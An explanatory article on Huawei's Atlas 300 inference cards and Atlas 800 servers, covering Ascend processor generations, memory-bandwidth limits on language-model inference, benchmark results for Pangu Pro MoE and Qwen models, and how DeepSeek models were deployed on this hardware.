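# Huawei's Atlas 300 inference cards and Atlas 800 servers in China's AI computing

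## What are the Atlas 300 cards and Atlas 800 servers?

Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, designs the Ascend family of artificial-intelligence processors and sells them in products named Atlas. An Atlas 300 is a card that plugs into an expansion slot of an ordinary server, and an Atlas 800 is a complete server. Huawei launched an Atlas 300 card and an Atlas 800 server for training neural networks in Shanghai on 19 September 2019 (Huawei, 2019). It has since used both names for several generations of hardware, which makes them confusing. One Atlas 800 may be a host for eight small video-analysis cards, while another holds sixteen large processor dies and a terabyte of fast memory. Chinese organisations now run large language models, the programs behind chatbots, on both sorts of machine, and how well a particular card or server suits that work depends largely on its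 memory.

### How a language model runs

A language model is a neural network: a fixed procedure plus a very large set of numbers, its weights, which come out of training. Inference means running the finished model to get answers. Text goes in and comes out as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the work falls into two stages. In prefill the processor takes in the whole prompt at once. It fetches each weight from memory and applies it to hundreds or thousands of tokens together, so the speed of its arithmetic sets the pace. In decode the model writes its answer one token at a time, and for every new token the processor has to fetch the weights again. (Models of the mixture-of-experts type, DeepSeek's among them, use only part of their weights for any one token. That lightens the load without changing the principle.)

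A short calculation shows how lopsided decode is. A weight stored in 16 bits takes up two bytes, and for a single user the processor does two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition. That makes one operation per byte. *SGEMM-cube* (2025), a paper on matrix arithmetic for the original Ascend 910, divides that chip's 256 trillion operations per second by its memory bandwidth of 1.2 trillion bytes per second. The chip needs about 213 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. Nvidia's A100 needs 153 and its H100 needs 295, so the imbalance is not peculiar to Huawei. A chip that decodes for one user leaves more than 99 per cent of its arithmetic idle, and its speed has a simple ceiling:

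tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

A model with eight billion weights occupies 16 GB at 16 bits each. For one user, it can generate at most 100 tokens per second with memory that delivers 1,600 GB per second, and at most 25 with memory that delivers 408 GB per second. Operators get more out of the same hardware by batching, which means decoding for many users at once so that each fetched weight serves all of them. Batching takes up memory capacity, though, because every conversation needs its own store of intermediate results, the KV cache, alongside the weights. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) describes how Huawei's engineers started from these limits when they designed a model for the company's own hardware. They first discarded the designs that a single server's memory bandwidth and latency ruled out, then simulated the rest in detail.

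Memory capacity also matters, because a model that does not fit in the processors' memory cannot run at full speed. *ENEC* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei, gives the example of Llama-3.1-405B, which needs about 910 GB in a 16-bit format. A server with eight Ascend 910B2 processors has 512 GB. The remaining weights must sit in the slower memory of the server's ordinary processors (CPUs) and be transferred to the Ascend processors during the computation. When Yang and colleagues ran a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, with its weights spread out this way, memory access took up 78 to 85 per cent of the running time.

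Quantization means storing and computing with fewer bits. Halving the bits halves the space a model needs and doubles the maximum decode speed, at some risk to accuracy. The W8A8 scheme uses 8 bits each for the weights and the activations, which are the values passing through the network; W4A8 cuts the weights to 4 bits. The hardware has to support the format. The 910B handles 4-bit and 8-bit integers and several floating-point formats, according to *Vectorization Of Narrow Matrix Multiplication for Ascend AI Inference Acceleration* (2026), but it lacks FP8, the 8-bit floating-point format that DeepSeek uses. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), most of them Huawei employees, argue in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* that 8-bit integers (INT8) are about as efficient as FP8. That may well be true for speed, but using INT8 still requires converting the model.

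### The Da Vinci core and CANN

Every Ascend processor is an array of Da Vinci cores. Each core has a cube unit, which multiplies small blocks of two matrices; a vector unit, which works through lists of numbers element by element; and a scalar unit, which controls the flow of the program. Nearly all the advertised speed comes from the cube. According to TechInsights' *Huawei*, a profile by the chip-analysis firm, each of the original 910's 32 cores contains 4,096 multiply-and-add units running at 1 GHz. Counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations, that comes to roughly 260 trillion per second, in line with the rated 256 TFLOPS. (One TFLOPS is a trillion floating-point operations per second; for integer arithmetic the unit is TOPS.)

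In the 910B, Huawei moved the cube and vector units onto separate cores, usually with two vector cores for each cube core. According to *AscendFHE* (2026), the two kinds of core can exchange data only through the memory they share, and software has to synchronise them. Poorly arranged transfers leave the cube cores idle.

CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks) is the software that manages all this. Zuo and colleagues describe three layers: a driver that controls the hardware, a runtime that executes models and allocates memory, and libraries of ready-made operations, including those for communication between processors. A graph engine also compiles a whole model into an efficient sequence of steps. CANN does for Ascend what CUDA does for Nvidia's processors, and an adapter connects it to PyTorch, the framework most researchers use to write their models.

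Accounts differ on how much work it takes to move from Nvidia. Zuo and colleagues call porting almost free of friction. Xue, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapted scientific programs to the 910 series at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. In *Ascend to Science*, they report that efficient code often needs restructuring around the hardware, because the programmer must explicitly direct the movement of data. Even at Huawei, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MindVL*, found the convolution operations in CANN 8.0 so inefficient that they replaced them with matrix multiplications. These accounts are compatible, because a customer who runs a model that others have already adapted may notice little, while the people who adapt a new one have to deal with the hardware directly. Serving programs, which queue and batch users' requests, also need adapting. vLLM-Ascend, an add-on to the widely used open-source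 program vLLM, replaces large parts of the original, and *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) reports that it only partly matches the Nvidia version's features.

### One name, two kinds of server

The Atlas 800 model 3000 is a server two rack units high, with two Huawei-designed Kunpeng 920 CPUs and room for up to eight Atlas 300 cards. It has no AI processor of its own. The model 3010 uses Intel CPUs and takes up to seven cards. Huawei's 2020 brochure, *Atlas AI Computing Solution*, pairs both servers with the first Atlas 300I, but its *Ascend Product Overview* now lists four later cards for them, including the Atlas 300I Duo. The Duo can also be used in other manufacturers' servers.

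The second kind of Atlas 800 has large processors built in. The first model, the 9000, has eight Ascend 910 processors and four Kunpeng CPUs in a case four rack units high. TechInsights dates it to the first quarter of 2020. The 9010 is a version with Intel CPUs. Huawei dropped the four-digit numbers for the next generation, A2, which consists of the 800T A2 for training and the 800I A2 for inference, each with eight 910B processors. The T and I describe the market more than the capability, since Huawei notes that its training products also do inference. Huawei's *Atlas 800I A2 Inference Server User Guide* (2025) lists cloud and internet companies, telecoms carriers, government, transport, finance, universities and electric power as the intended customers.

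That guide calls the processor "Ascend 910", a name Huawei's documents often use for every generation. The letter that marks a generation, as in 910C, matters because the chips differ in design and manufacturer. The Taiwanese company TSMC made the first 910 until American sanctions cut Huawei off, according to TechInsights. The compute dies of the current 910C come from SMIC, a Chinese foundry, according to Glenn Lockwood's online notes on Ascend hardware.

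The third generation, A3, also changes what counts as a processor. A 910C is a package of two dies, each a single piece of silicon. Huawei counts each die as one processor in *A200T A3 Box8 SuperPoD/Atlas 800I A3 SuperPoD/Atlas 800T A3 SuperPoD*, a page about assigning jobs to processors. Two of these processors make a module, and a server holds eight modules, for a total of sixteen processors. Zuo and colleagues instead count each package as one processor, which gives eight per node in the CloudMatrix384, the large Huawei system that joins 48 such nodes. Anyone comparing speeds "per processor" or "per card" across the two generations has to check which unit the figure refers to, or the result may be off by a factor of two.

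### From the Atlas 300I to the 300I Duo

The Atlas 300 cards are similarly split between large and small processors. The 2019 training card, later sold as the Atlas 300T, has one Ascend 910 with 32 GB of HBM, the costly stacked memory used in leading AI processors, and draws up to 300 watts. It reaches 256 TFLOPS, and a Pro version reaches 280.

The inference line started with much lower performance. The first Atlas 300I, in Huawei's 2020 brochure, is a half-length card with 32 GB of LPDDR4X, a cheap, slow type of memory used in phones. It has a memory bandwidth of 204.8 GB per second, a speed of 88 TOPS with 8-bit integers, and a maximum power of 67 watts. Its models 3000 and 3010 differ in their connectors and share their model numbers with the Atlas 800 hosts. The card's memory size, bandwidth and speed are exactly four times those of the Atlas 200 module in the same brochure, which has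 a single Ascend 310 with 8 GB. The card evidently carries four Ascend 310s, each with its own 8 GB of memory.

The next cards used the newer Ascend 310P. They were the 300I Pro, the 300V and 300V Pro for video analysis, and the 300I Duo. The Duo is older than some press coverage suggests. Red Hot Cyber's *Huawei launches data center AI card* (2025) described it as a new product in October 2025, after the hardware reviewers Gamers Nexus had shown one. But Huawei had published the twelfth issue of the card's manual that April, and in May its engineers named the card as one of the two platforms for which they had designed Pangu Pro MoE. The similarly named Atlas 300I A2 is a different card, from the A2 generation.

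Huawei's *Atlas 300I Duo Inference Card User Guide* (2025) describes a full-height, full-length card that occupies one slot and weighs 910 grams. Its two processors together have 16 Da Vinci cores and 16 CPU cores at 1.9 GHz. The card has 48 or 96 GB of LPDDR4X memory with error correction, depending on the version, and a total bandwidth of 408 GB per second. It connects to its host through 16 lanes of PCIe 4.0, the standard expansion slot, and draws at most 150 watts. Peak speed is 280 TOPS with 8-bit integers, or 1.86 TOPS per watt. Red Hot Cyber gives 140 TFLOPS, which is consistent with 16-bit speed usually being half of 8-bit speed. Fixed circuits decode up to 256 streams of high-definition video at 30 frames per second, or 32 streams of 4K video at 60 frames per second. For encoding, the limits are 48 and 6 streams. The circuits also decode 1,024 JPEG images per second at 4K resolution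 and encode 512. An operator can divide each processor into up to seven virtual processors, each with one, two or four cores, and rent them out or assign them separately.

The 408 GB per second in the bandwidth entry is for the "entire card". Each of the Duo's two processors has half the memory and half the bandwidth, about 204 GB per second, so a single processor gets no more bandwidth than the whole first-generation card had. Huawei Cloud's *Kunpeng AI Inference-accelerated ECSs*, a page about rented machines, lists one processor, or half a Duo, with 140 TOPS and 24 GB of memory. (The page gives its bandwidth as 240.8 GB per second, probably 204.8 with two digits swapped.) A language model can use the full 408 GB per second only if the software splits the model across both processors, which must then exchange intermediate results for every token.

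This design suits the work Huawei had in mind. Huawei's product page, *Atlas 300I Duo Inference Card*, lists retrieval and clustering, content review, optical character recognition, voice analysis and video analysis as uses, and internet companies, smart cities and transport as markets. It does not mention language models. Huawei also advertises real-time analysis of 128 high-definition video channels per card, against 80 for the first 300I, and its *Atlas 800 Inference Server* lists 640 channels for a model 3000 with eight of the older cards. Image recognition can run well on slow memory. ResNet-50, a standard network for the task, has about 25 million weights, which take up about 50 MB at 16 bits, and it uses most of them many times on a single picture. A card for this work needs fast arithmetic and a fast video decoder, and the Duo has both. Generating text with a model hundreds of times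 larger is limited by memory bandwidth instead.

### The figures side by side

The table compares the Duo with the three generations of servers that have built-in processors. Server totals are the figures for one processor multiplied by the number of processors, and all speeds are theoretical peaks. Dashes mean that Huawei's overviews of the later servers don't give their power draw.

| | Atlas 300I Duo | Atlas 800 (model 9000) | Atlas 800I A2 | Atlas 800 A3 |
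|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 2 × Ascend 310P | 8 × Ascend 910 | 8 × Ascend 910B | 8 × Ascend 910C (16 dies) |
| Memory type | LPDDR4X | HBM | HBM | HBM |
| Memory size | 48 or 96 GB | 256 GB | 512 GB (256 GB in a smaller version) | 1,024 GB |
| Total bandwidth | 0.408 TB/s | 9.8 TB/s | 12.8–14.4 TB/s | 25.6 TB/s |
| 16-bit speed | 140 TFLOPS | 2,000, 2,240 or 2,560 TFLOPS | about 2,400 TFLOPS, more in faster grades | about 6,000 TFLOPS |
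| 8-bit integer speed | 280 TOPS | about 4,100 TOPS | about 4,700 TOPS, more in faster grades | about 12,000 TOPS |
| Maximum power | 150 W | 5.6 kW | – | – |

For the model 9000, Huawei's *Atlas 800 Training Server* lists three speed grades, which work out at 250, 280 and 320 TFLOPS per processor. The 910B's specifications are less clear, because it also comes in grades and Huawei's server guides do not name them. Xue and colleagues list it with 20 cube cores, 294.9 TFLOPS, 64 GB of memory and 1.6 TB per second of bandwidth. The 910B2 that Yang and colleagues used has 24 cube cores, which would give it about 354 TFLOPS at the same clock rate. Chen and colleagues at Huawei list Ascend cards at 376 and 400 TFLOPS and put the 910B's bandwidth at 1.8 TB per second. Because these figures vary so much, "a server with eight 910Bs" is an incomplete description. Memory varies too. The 800I A2 comes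 with 32 GB or 64 GB per processor, and AISBench's *Evaluating DeepSeek-R1’s Mathematical Capabilities Based on Ascend 800I-A2* specifies the 64 GB version.

The sources agree more closely about the 910C. *AMLA* (2025) and Xue and colleagues both list 64 GB of memory and 1.6 TB per second of memory bandwidth per die. A Huawei figure for computing speed can be derived from Zuo and colleagues, who report 6,688 tokens per second in prefill, or 4.45 tokens per second for each TFLOPS. This implies about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second for a package, or 750 trillion per die. The 16-bit rate would be half that, about 375 trillion per die, close to the 378.9 trillion that Xue and colleagues give. Xue and colleagues count 25 cube cores per die and Zuo and colleagues count 24, which may again reflect different grades of the chip.

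The larger version of the Duo has more memory than a single 910B, 96 GB against 64, but only about a quarter of the bandwidth. Reading all its memory once takes the Duo 0.24 seconds and the 910B 0.04. A model that filled the memory and used all its weights for every token could therefore generate at most about four tokens per second for one user on the Duo and 25 on the 910B. Smaller models suit the Duo better, and Huawei's recommendations are consistent with this. In the list of supported models for MindIE-LLM, Huawei's own serving program, an eight-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 runs on one Duo, two processors of an 800I A2 or one card of an 800I A3. The 70-billion-weight version is listed with eight processors of the A2 or four cards of the A3, and with no Duo configuration.

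## How fast do they run language models?

The Atlas 300I Duo can generate at most about 13 tokens per second for one user when it runs a dense model with 32 billion 8-bit weights. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, so the card has to read all 32 GB each time. Huawei gives the card's memory bandwidth as 408 GB per second, which allows at most 408 ÷ 32 = 12.75 full reads per second.

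Even that depends on how the software divides the model. On the 96 GB version, all 32 GB would fit in one processor's half of the memory, but that processor reads only 204 GB per second and would generate about 6 tokens per second. Putting the first half of the model's layers on one processor and the second half on the other is no faster for a single user, because each processor waits while the other spends 78 milliseconds (ms) reading its 16 GB. To use both memories at once, the software has to split every layer between the two processors, a method called tensor parallelism. Hardware Corner's *Huawei’s Atlas 300I Duo offers 96GB VRAM for local LLMs under $1500*, an August 2025 article for hobbyists, says that the two bandwidths do not combine for inference, which is true of the first two arrangements but not of tensor parallelism.

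Batching eight users together raises the group's ceiling to about 100 tokens per second, while each user still gets 13. The Duo can perform 280 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or nearly 690 for every byte it can read. Each user needs only two operations per byte, so in principle about 340 users could share each reading of the model's weights. In practice the limit is lower, because the processors also have to read each user's KV cache for every token.

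### Huawei's tests of Pangu Pro MoE

The most detailed speed tests of the Duo come from Huawei. *Pangu Pro MoE*, a May 2025 paper by its engineers, reports tests of the model of that name on the Duo and the Atlas 800I A2. The model has 72 billion weights and uses about 16 billion for each token. The tests used the W8A8 format and prompts of 2,048 tokens.

| | Atlas 800I A2 | Atlas 300I Duo |
|---|---|---|
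| Prefill, two prompts at once | 4,828 tokens/s per card (0.42 s) | 1,055 tokens/s per card (1.94 s) |
| Decode, one user | 18 ms per token | about 50 ms per token |
| Decode, many users | 1,148 tokens/s per card (456 users, 99 ms per token) | 201 tokens/s per card (80 users, 99.5 ms per token) |
| Decode with multi-token prediction | 1,528 tokens/s per card (584 users, 96 ms per token) | 321 tokens/s per card (128 users, 99.7 ms per token) |

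A "card" in the 800I A2 column is a single 910B processor, while a Duo card has two 310P processors. Decode ran on four cards in both cases, and the user counts are totals for all four. On the Duo cards, 80 users each received a token every 99.5 ms, which is 804 tokens per second in total, 201 per card, or about 100 per 310P. Prefill ran on two Duo cards, and the timings imply two cards for the 800I A2 as well.

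Multi-token prediction lets the model predict several tokens ahead and check them in one pass, so one reading of the weights can yield more than one token. Huawei notes that its figures assume a high acceptance rate, meaning that most predictions are correct. The gains of 33 per cent on the 800I A2 and 60 per cent on the Duo also come partly from larger batches and other optimizations made at the same time.

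Card for card, the 800I A2 was 5.7 times as fast as the Duo in decode and 4.6 times as fast in prefill. A 910B has about four times the Duo's bandwidth, which explains most of the difference in decode. The difference in prefill is harder to explain, because the 910B's arithmetic is only about twice as fast. If each of the 16.5 billion active weights takes two operations per token, the Duo performed about 35 trillion operations per second in prefill, 12 per cent of its peak. The 910B performed about 159 trillion, or 31 per cent of the 512 trillion that the engineers give for a processor in the 800T A2 training server. The Duo cards have to exchange data through the host's PCIe slots, which probably accounts for some of their shortfall from peak.

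The engineers also ran two dense models on the 800I A2. With a limit of 100 ms per token, Pangu Pro MoE generated 97 per cent more tokens than a model with 72 billion weights and 18 per cent more than one with 32 billion. The 18 per cent figure may slightly overstate the difference, because the test of the 32-billion model stopped at 336 users and 86 ms per token, below the limit.

Huawei ran all of these tests on its own model. It had also chosen the model's design based on simulated output on these two machines, at 100 ms per token on the Duo and 50 ms on the 800I A2. Customers running a different model will probably get lower speeds.

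### Where the time goes

Four Duo cards can together read 1,632 GB per second, so they need about 10 ms to read the roughly 16 GB of weights needed for each token. Huawei measured about 50 ms. Much of the remaining 40 ms, which is only about 0.8 ms for each of the model's 48 layers, is probably coordination. Eight processors share the model, and in each layer they have to exchange partial results before any of them can continue. Every exchange has a fixed delay, even when it carries very little data, as it does for one user.

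The 800I A2 results are consistent with this. For a single user, the dense 32-billion-parameter model took 16 ms per token and Pangu Pro MoE took 18 ms, although the dense model read twice as many weights. When Huawei profiled that server, it attributed only 29 per cent of the time to transferring weights and most of the rest to the KV cache, computation and communication.

With 80 users, the Duo works much closer to the limit of its memory bandwidth. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a few blocks of weights, called experts, for each token, but 80 users together need almost all of them. The cards therefore read the full 72 GB of weights, which takes 44 ms. Based on the model's dimensions, each user's KV cache is about 0.4 GB at 16 bits, and reading all 80 caches takes another 20 ms. Together, these reads account for 64 ms of the measured 99.5 ms per token. Going from one user to 80 doubled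 the wait for each token and raised total output from 20 to 804 tokens per second.

Huawei reached these speeds partly by changing the model. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, the experts a token needs may be on only a few of the processors, while the others sit idle. Pangu Pro MoE divides its 64 experts into eight groups and uses exactly one from each group for every token, which balances the load across processors.

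The engineers also divided different parts of the model among the processors in different ways. In their Duo server, each CPU controls four of the eight processors, and communication between the CPUs adds delay. Each set of four processors therefore handles attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, for half the users on its own. The software spreads the experts over four pairs of processors and splits each expert between the two processors in its pair. Four more experts, which every token uses, run across all eight processors. The engineers halved the data exchanged after attention by rearranging the exchanges, and some of the remaining exchanges take place while the processors are still calculating.

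Two new operators (the steps that make up a computation) reduced the time spent on memory access. Under heavy load, attention took up 30 to 50 per cent of inference time, and moving the KV cache accounted for about 70 per cent of that. One of the operators, MulAttention, moves the cache in larger blocks and fetches the next block while the processor works on the current one. According to *Pangu Pro MoE*, it made attention 4.5 times as fast, which would cut total inference time by 23 to 39 per cent.

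SwiftGMM handles the experts' matrix multiplications, which took more than half the time under heavy load. It uses records of earlier runs to choose how to divide the matrices, and it loads whole matrices into the Duo's large on-chip cache so that the processor doesn't have to fetch them repeatedly. With SwiftGMM, the unit that brings in data from memory was busy up to 95 per cent of the time. Both operators help most when there are many users, but they can do little about the delays between processors that slow down responses to a single user.

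Storing the weights in 4 bits would reduce the amount of data read from memory, but it would also lower accuracy. On a programming test, the model lost 3.7 points with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations (W4A8), and 0.4 points with both in 8 bits (W8A8).

### What users have measured

Outside tests of the Duo are scarce, and most are users' notes. The most informative is DesistDaydream's *Ascend Plugin*, last changed in May 2026. DesistDaydream ran Qwen3-32B, a dense model from Alibaba, on four 310P processors, the equivalent of two Duo cards, with 256-token prompts and 128-token answers. The 16-bit weights took up about 64 GB. That is twice the data of the 8-bit example at twice the bandwidth, so the ceiling is again about 13 tokens per second. One user got 7.65 tokens per second, or 60 per cent of the ceiling. Eight users got 47 in total, and the time per token rose only from 129 to 154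 ms. When DesistDaydream submitted 200 prompts of about 1,000 tokens together, output reached 71 tokens per second.

In the same notes, a test of a much smaller model suggests that the missing time went to overhead. Qwen3-0.6B has 0.6 billion weights, which the four processors could read in under 2 ms, yet each token took 60 ms, so nearly all of that time must be overhead. Running the model on four processors instead of one raised its output only from 209 to at most 277 tokens per second.

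The software ran in eager mode, in which the host sends the processors one operation at a time. A processor can finish a small operation before the next one arrives. vLLM's *Atlas 300I*, an earlier guide to running vLLM on these cards, allows only eager mode. The newer guide, vLLM's *Atlas 300I DUO*, also offers a graph mode, in which the processors replay a recorded sequence of operations, but it limits the number of recordings when several processors share a model.

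Other users got less from the hardware. Ascend-SACT's *Qwen3.5-27B基于vLLMAscend框架部署指导*, a deployment guide, records 11 tokens per second in total for eight users with the newer Qwen3.5-27B, again on four 310P processors with 16-bit weights. Each token took 628 ms, more than nine times the time needed to read the weights. The prompts and answers were longer, at 1,024 tokens each, but the software probably mattered more, since only a nightly development build supported the model. In *Npu 310p3 的生成速率* ("Generation speed of the 310P3 NPU"), a question on the vLLM forum, a user reports about 6 tokens per second from Qwen2.5-72B on eight processors, where the ceiling for one user is about 11 tokens per second.

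Early software slowed the larger processors too. Another forum post, *Question about vllm-ascend performance*, reports 10 tokens per second from Qwen3-32B on four 910B3 processors. Huawei's figure of 16 ms per token for a dense model of that size equals about 61 tokens per second, though Huawei may have used smaller weights. The *xLLM Technical Report* (2025), written by the developers of a competing serving program, reports that xLLM running Qwen3 models on 910B processors had up to 1.9 times the output of vLLM-Ascend and 1.7 times that of Huawei's MindIE. Because results differ this much on the same chips, a reported speed means little without the name and version of the serving program.

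### A cheap card with slow memory

Hobbyists outside China noticed the Duo because of its price. In August 2025 Hardware Corner found the 96 GB version on the trading site Alibaba for under $1,500, though the same article also gives a price of $1,500 to $2,000 before shipping and import fees. It calls this an unprecedented amount of memory for the money, but it also lists a mini-PC with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 and 128 GB of shared memory for about $1,700, which is less per gigabyte and buys a complete computer. Four used Nvidia RTX 3090 cards would also provide 96 GB. They would cost about $3,200, but each reads memory at 936 GB per second, more than twice the rate of a whole Duo.

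Hardware Corner also cites about 15 tokens per second for Qwen3-32B on the Duo, but gives no source or test conditions. One card serving one user could not reach that speed with 8-bit weights. With 4-bit weights the limit is about 25 tokens per second, so the figure is possible.

The card is also awkward to install. It works only under Linux, and Hardware Corner warns that it may not run on an ordinary PC motherboard. It has no fan, so it relies on a server's airflow for cooling. According to Red Hot Cyber, which mentions a price of about $1,400, Gamers Nexus took a card apart in October 2025 and found a graphene pad and an aluminium heatsink. Gamers Nexus did not measure the card's speed during the teardown, and said it planned to get an Atlas 800 server with a Kunpeng 920 CPU before testing it.

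Huawei's MindIE-LLM software supports the versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion weights on the Duo, but lists the 32- and 72-billion versions only for Atlas 800 servers. Huawei recommends one Duo card for the 7-billion version and two for the 14-billion version. In a tuning guide for a 70-billion-weight model on two Duo cards, Huawei acknowledges that the model performs poorly without tuning.

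*Pangu Pro MoE* calls the Duo's ratio of cost to performance excellent but gives no prices. In its decode test, one 910B did the work of 5.7 Duos. At $1,500 per Duo, a data centre would save money by choosing Duos over 910Bs only if a 910B cost more than about $8,600, before counting host servers and electricity. The 910B uses less electricity per token. The paper gives 310 watts as the maximum for one processor in the 800T A2, against 150 watts for a Duo. If the processors in the 800I A2 draw about the same, a 910B generates 3.7 tokens per joule at full power and a Duo 1.3.

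## How was DeepSeek served on Atlas hardware?

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, which reasons at length before it answers, in January 2025. Each has 671 billion weights, which DeepSeek published in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. The Ascend 910B does not support FP8, so operators had to convert the weights. They take up 1.34 TB in BF16, a 16-bit format, and 0.67 TB in INT8, an 8-bit integer format.

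An Atlas 800I A2 with eight 64 GB processors has 512 GB of memory. Two of these servers, or one Atlas 800 A3 node with 1,024 GB, can hold the INT8 version. The BF16 version would fit in three A2 servers, but *Deploy DeepSeek‑V3 on Ascend*, an early guide from the Huawei Cloud Developer Alliance, calls for four. One likely reason is that the model's 256 experts and 128 attention heads do not divide evenly among 24 processors.

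With INT8 weights loaded, two A2 servers have about 353 GB of memory left, or 22 GB per processor. Intermediate results and communication buffers take some of this, and the KV cache takes much of the rest. DeepSeek's cache is small for a model of this size because its attention method stores a compressed record of 576 numbers per token in each of 61 layers. At 16 bits, this takes 70 KB per token, or 0.35 GB for a conversation of 5,000 tokens. But processors that share the attention work each keep a full copy, so a group of four needs 1.4 GB for the same conversation.

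Published server counts differ mostly because of the number format of the weights. CTyun, China Telecom's cloud service, asks for four 800I A2 servers with BF16 weights and two with INT8. *Deploying DeepSeek R1 on Huawei Ascend 910B*, by the blogger Architect, gives two machines for BF16, but with 32 processors between them. Architect's machines had x86 CPUs, not the Kunpeng CPUs of the 800I A2, so they were probably a different model with sixteen 910Bs each. Together they would have as much memory as four 800I A2s.

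MindIE-LLM lists DeepSeek-V3.2 with 32 processors in Atlas 800I A2 servers, twice as many as V3.1, although the two models are about the same size and both can use W8A8. The weights would fit in half the memory, so the higher count is probably due to a software limit.

### From download to running service

In CTyun's guide, which uses MindIE, the operator first converts the FP8 files to BF16 with a script. Architect reports that DeepSeek's original script needs a processor with FP8 support, such as a recent Nvidia GPU, so operators had to convert the files on another machine. CTyun uses Huawei's version of the script, which runs on the Ascend servers.

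For a two-server installation, the operator then converts BF16 to INT8 with Huawei's compression tool, msModelSlim. This conversion, called quantization, scales each group of values to fit the range of an 8-bit integer. The tool fixes the activation scales for attention in advance, while MindIE recalculates those for the experts as the model runs. *DeepSeek在昇腾上的模型部署* ("Deploying DeepSeek models on Ascend", 2025), a guide from the Chinese model-sharing site Modelers, estimates that this step takes seven to eight hours. By CTyun's figures, the FP8, BF16 and INT8 files together take up about 2.5 TB of disk. Operators can avoid both conversions by downloading INT8 weights that China Telecom has already prepared.

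Next, the operator loads the MindIE image, a package with the serving program and the software it depends on, onto every server. The servers also need a shared file, the rank table, that lists the network address of each server and processor and numbers the processors from 0 to 15 for two servers, or from 0 to 31 for four. The processors have their own network ports, so the operator has to check their links and make sure their encryption settings match.

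A second file sets how MindIE divides the model. AISBench's two-server configuration arranges the sixteen processors in four groups of four. Each group handles attention for its own users and splits that work among its four processors. The experts are also divided into four sets, and four processors share every expert in a set. The file also limits the length of a conversation. CTyun's sample allows 4,096 tokens, which is too short for many of R1's answers, while AISBench allows 32,768.

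Finally, the operator starts MindIE on every server and sends a test question to the first one. In early 2025, loading the BF16 weights could take Architect more than an hour, although Huawei suggested a CPU-thread setting that would cut this to about ten minutes. MindIE often failed without writing anything to its configured log. Architect traced one failure to a missing Python package, using output in a hidden directory.

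### Did the conversion cost accuracy?

DeepSeek reports that R1 solves 97.3 per cent of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. AISBench tried to reproduce this score to within half a percentage point on the 800I A2, using 8-bit weights and activations (W8A8). In that test R1 solved 488 problems, or 97.6 per cent. It also answered 24 of the 30 questions correctly on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, scoring 80.0 per cent against DeepSeek's 79.8.

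However, AISBench ran each test once and always took the model's most probable next token, while DeepSeek averaged several runs and sampled tokens with some randomness. A score near 97 per cent on 500 questions has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, and a single AIME question is worth 3.3. The results rule out serious damage from quantization, but a small loss could easily go undetected. vLLM's *DeepSeek-R1*, a guide to running the same W8A8 model with vLLM-Ascend, also reports 80.0 on AIME, along with 72.2 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

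### Cloud services and appliances

Many customers left this work to a supplier. On 1 February 2025, Huawei Cloud and SiliconFlow, a Beijing start-up, announced a service that offered R1 and V3 to outside users. Pandaily's *Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Other Platforms Launch DeepSeek* reports the announcement from Huawei Cloud's WeChat account, which credits an inference engine developed in-house. In the *South China Morning Post*, Ben Jiang quotes Huawei Cloud's claim that performance matched that of DeepSeek models on "global premium" GPUs. Both reports identify the hardware only as Huawei's Ascend cloud service. It may have been Atlas 800 servers, but the announcement is not evidence for any particular model. (Huawei later described serving R1 on the much larger CloudMatrix 384.)

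China Telecom sells the hardware and software together as an appliance that customers install on their own premises. CTyun lists government, education, health care and smaller businesses as its markets. The inference appliance comes in three sizes:

| | One server | Two servers | Four servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest DeepSeek model | 70-billion-weight distilled model, BF16 | Full R1, INT8 | Full R1, INT8 |
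| Ascend 910B3 processors | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Processor memory | 512 GB | 1,024 GB | 2,048 GB |
| Management servers | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 400-gigabit switches | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each server also has four 48-core Kunpeng 920 CPUs, 1,536 GB of ordinary memory and two 3.2 TB data disks. The four-server version runs the same INT8 model as the two-server one, so its extra memory is for more users, longer conversations or a second copy of the model. China Telecom also sells a version for training and inference, again with one, two or four servers.

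The distilled models in the smallest appliance are existing Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained further on R1's answers, and they are much easier to run. The 70-billion-weight model takes up about 141 GB in BF16, and a separate CTyun guide describes running it on a single Atlas 800T A2. That is the training server, but the guide uses the MindIE image for the 800I A2, which is another sign that the difference between the T and I versions matters little for inference.

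### Which DeepSeek models run on the 300I Duo?

According to MindIE-LLM's support list, five of the six distilled models run on the Atlas 300I Duo, but the full models do not. The table shows how many cards the list recommends or requires. For the servers, a card means one 910B in the A2 and one two-die 910C package in the A3.

| Model | 300I Duo | 800I A2 | 800I A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
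| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | not listed | 8 | 4 |
| R1-0528, V3-0324 and V3.1 | not supported | 16 | 8 |
| V3.2 | not supported | 32 | 16 |

Huawei's tuning guide does, however, describe running the 70-billion-weight model on two Duo cards. The setup uses MindIE 2.0.RC1, and users get the software image from technical support. In BF16 the model fits only on the 96 GB version of the card, but in INT8 it takes 70 GB and would barely fit on two 48 GB cards. This is probably a special configuration that Huawei never added to the general list.

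The list should be read with some care, because it puts Qwen3-Coder-480B on four Duo cards, which have at most 384 GB of memory in total. The model would need about 480 GB in 8-bit, the smallest format the list marks for it.

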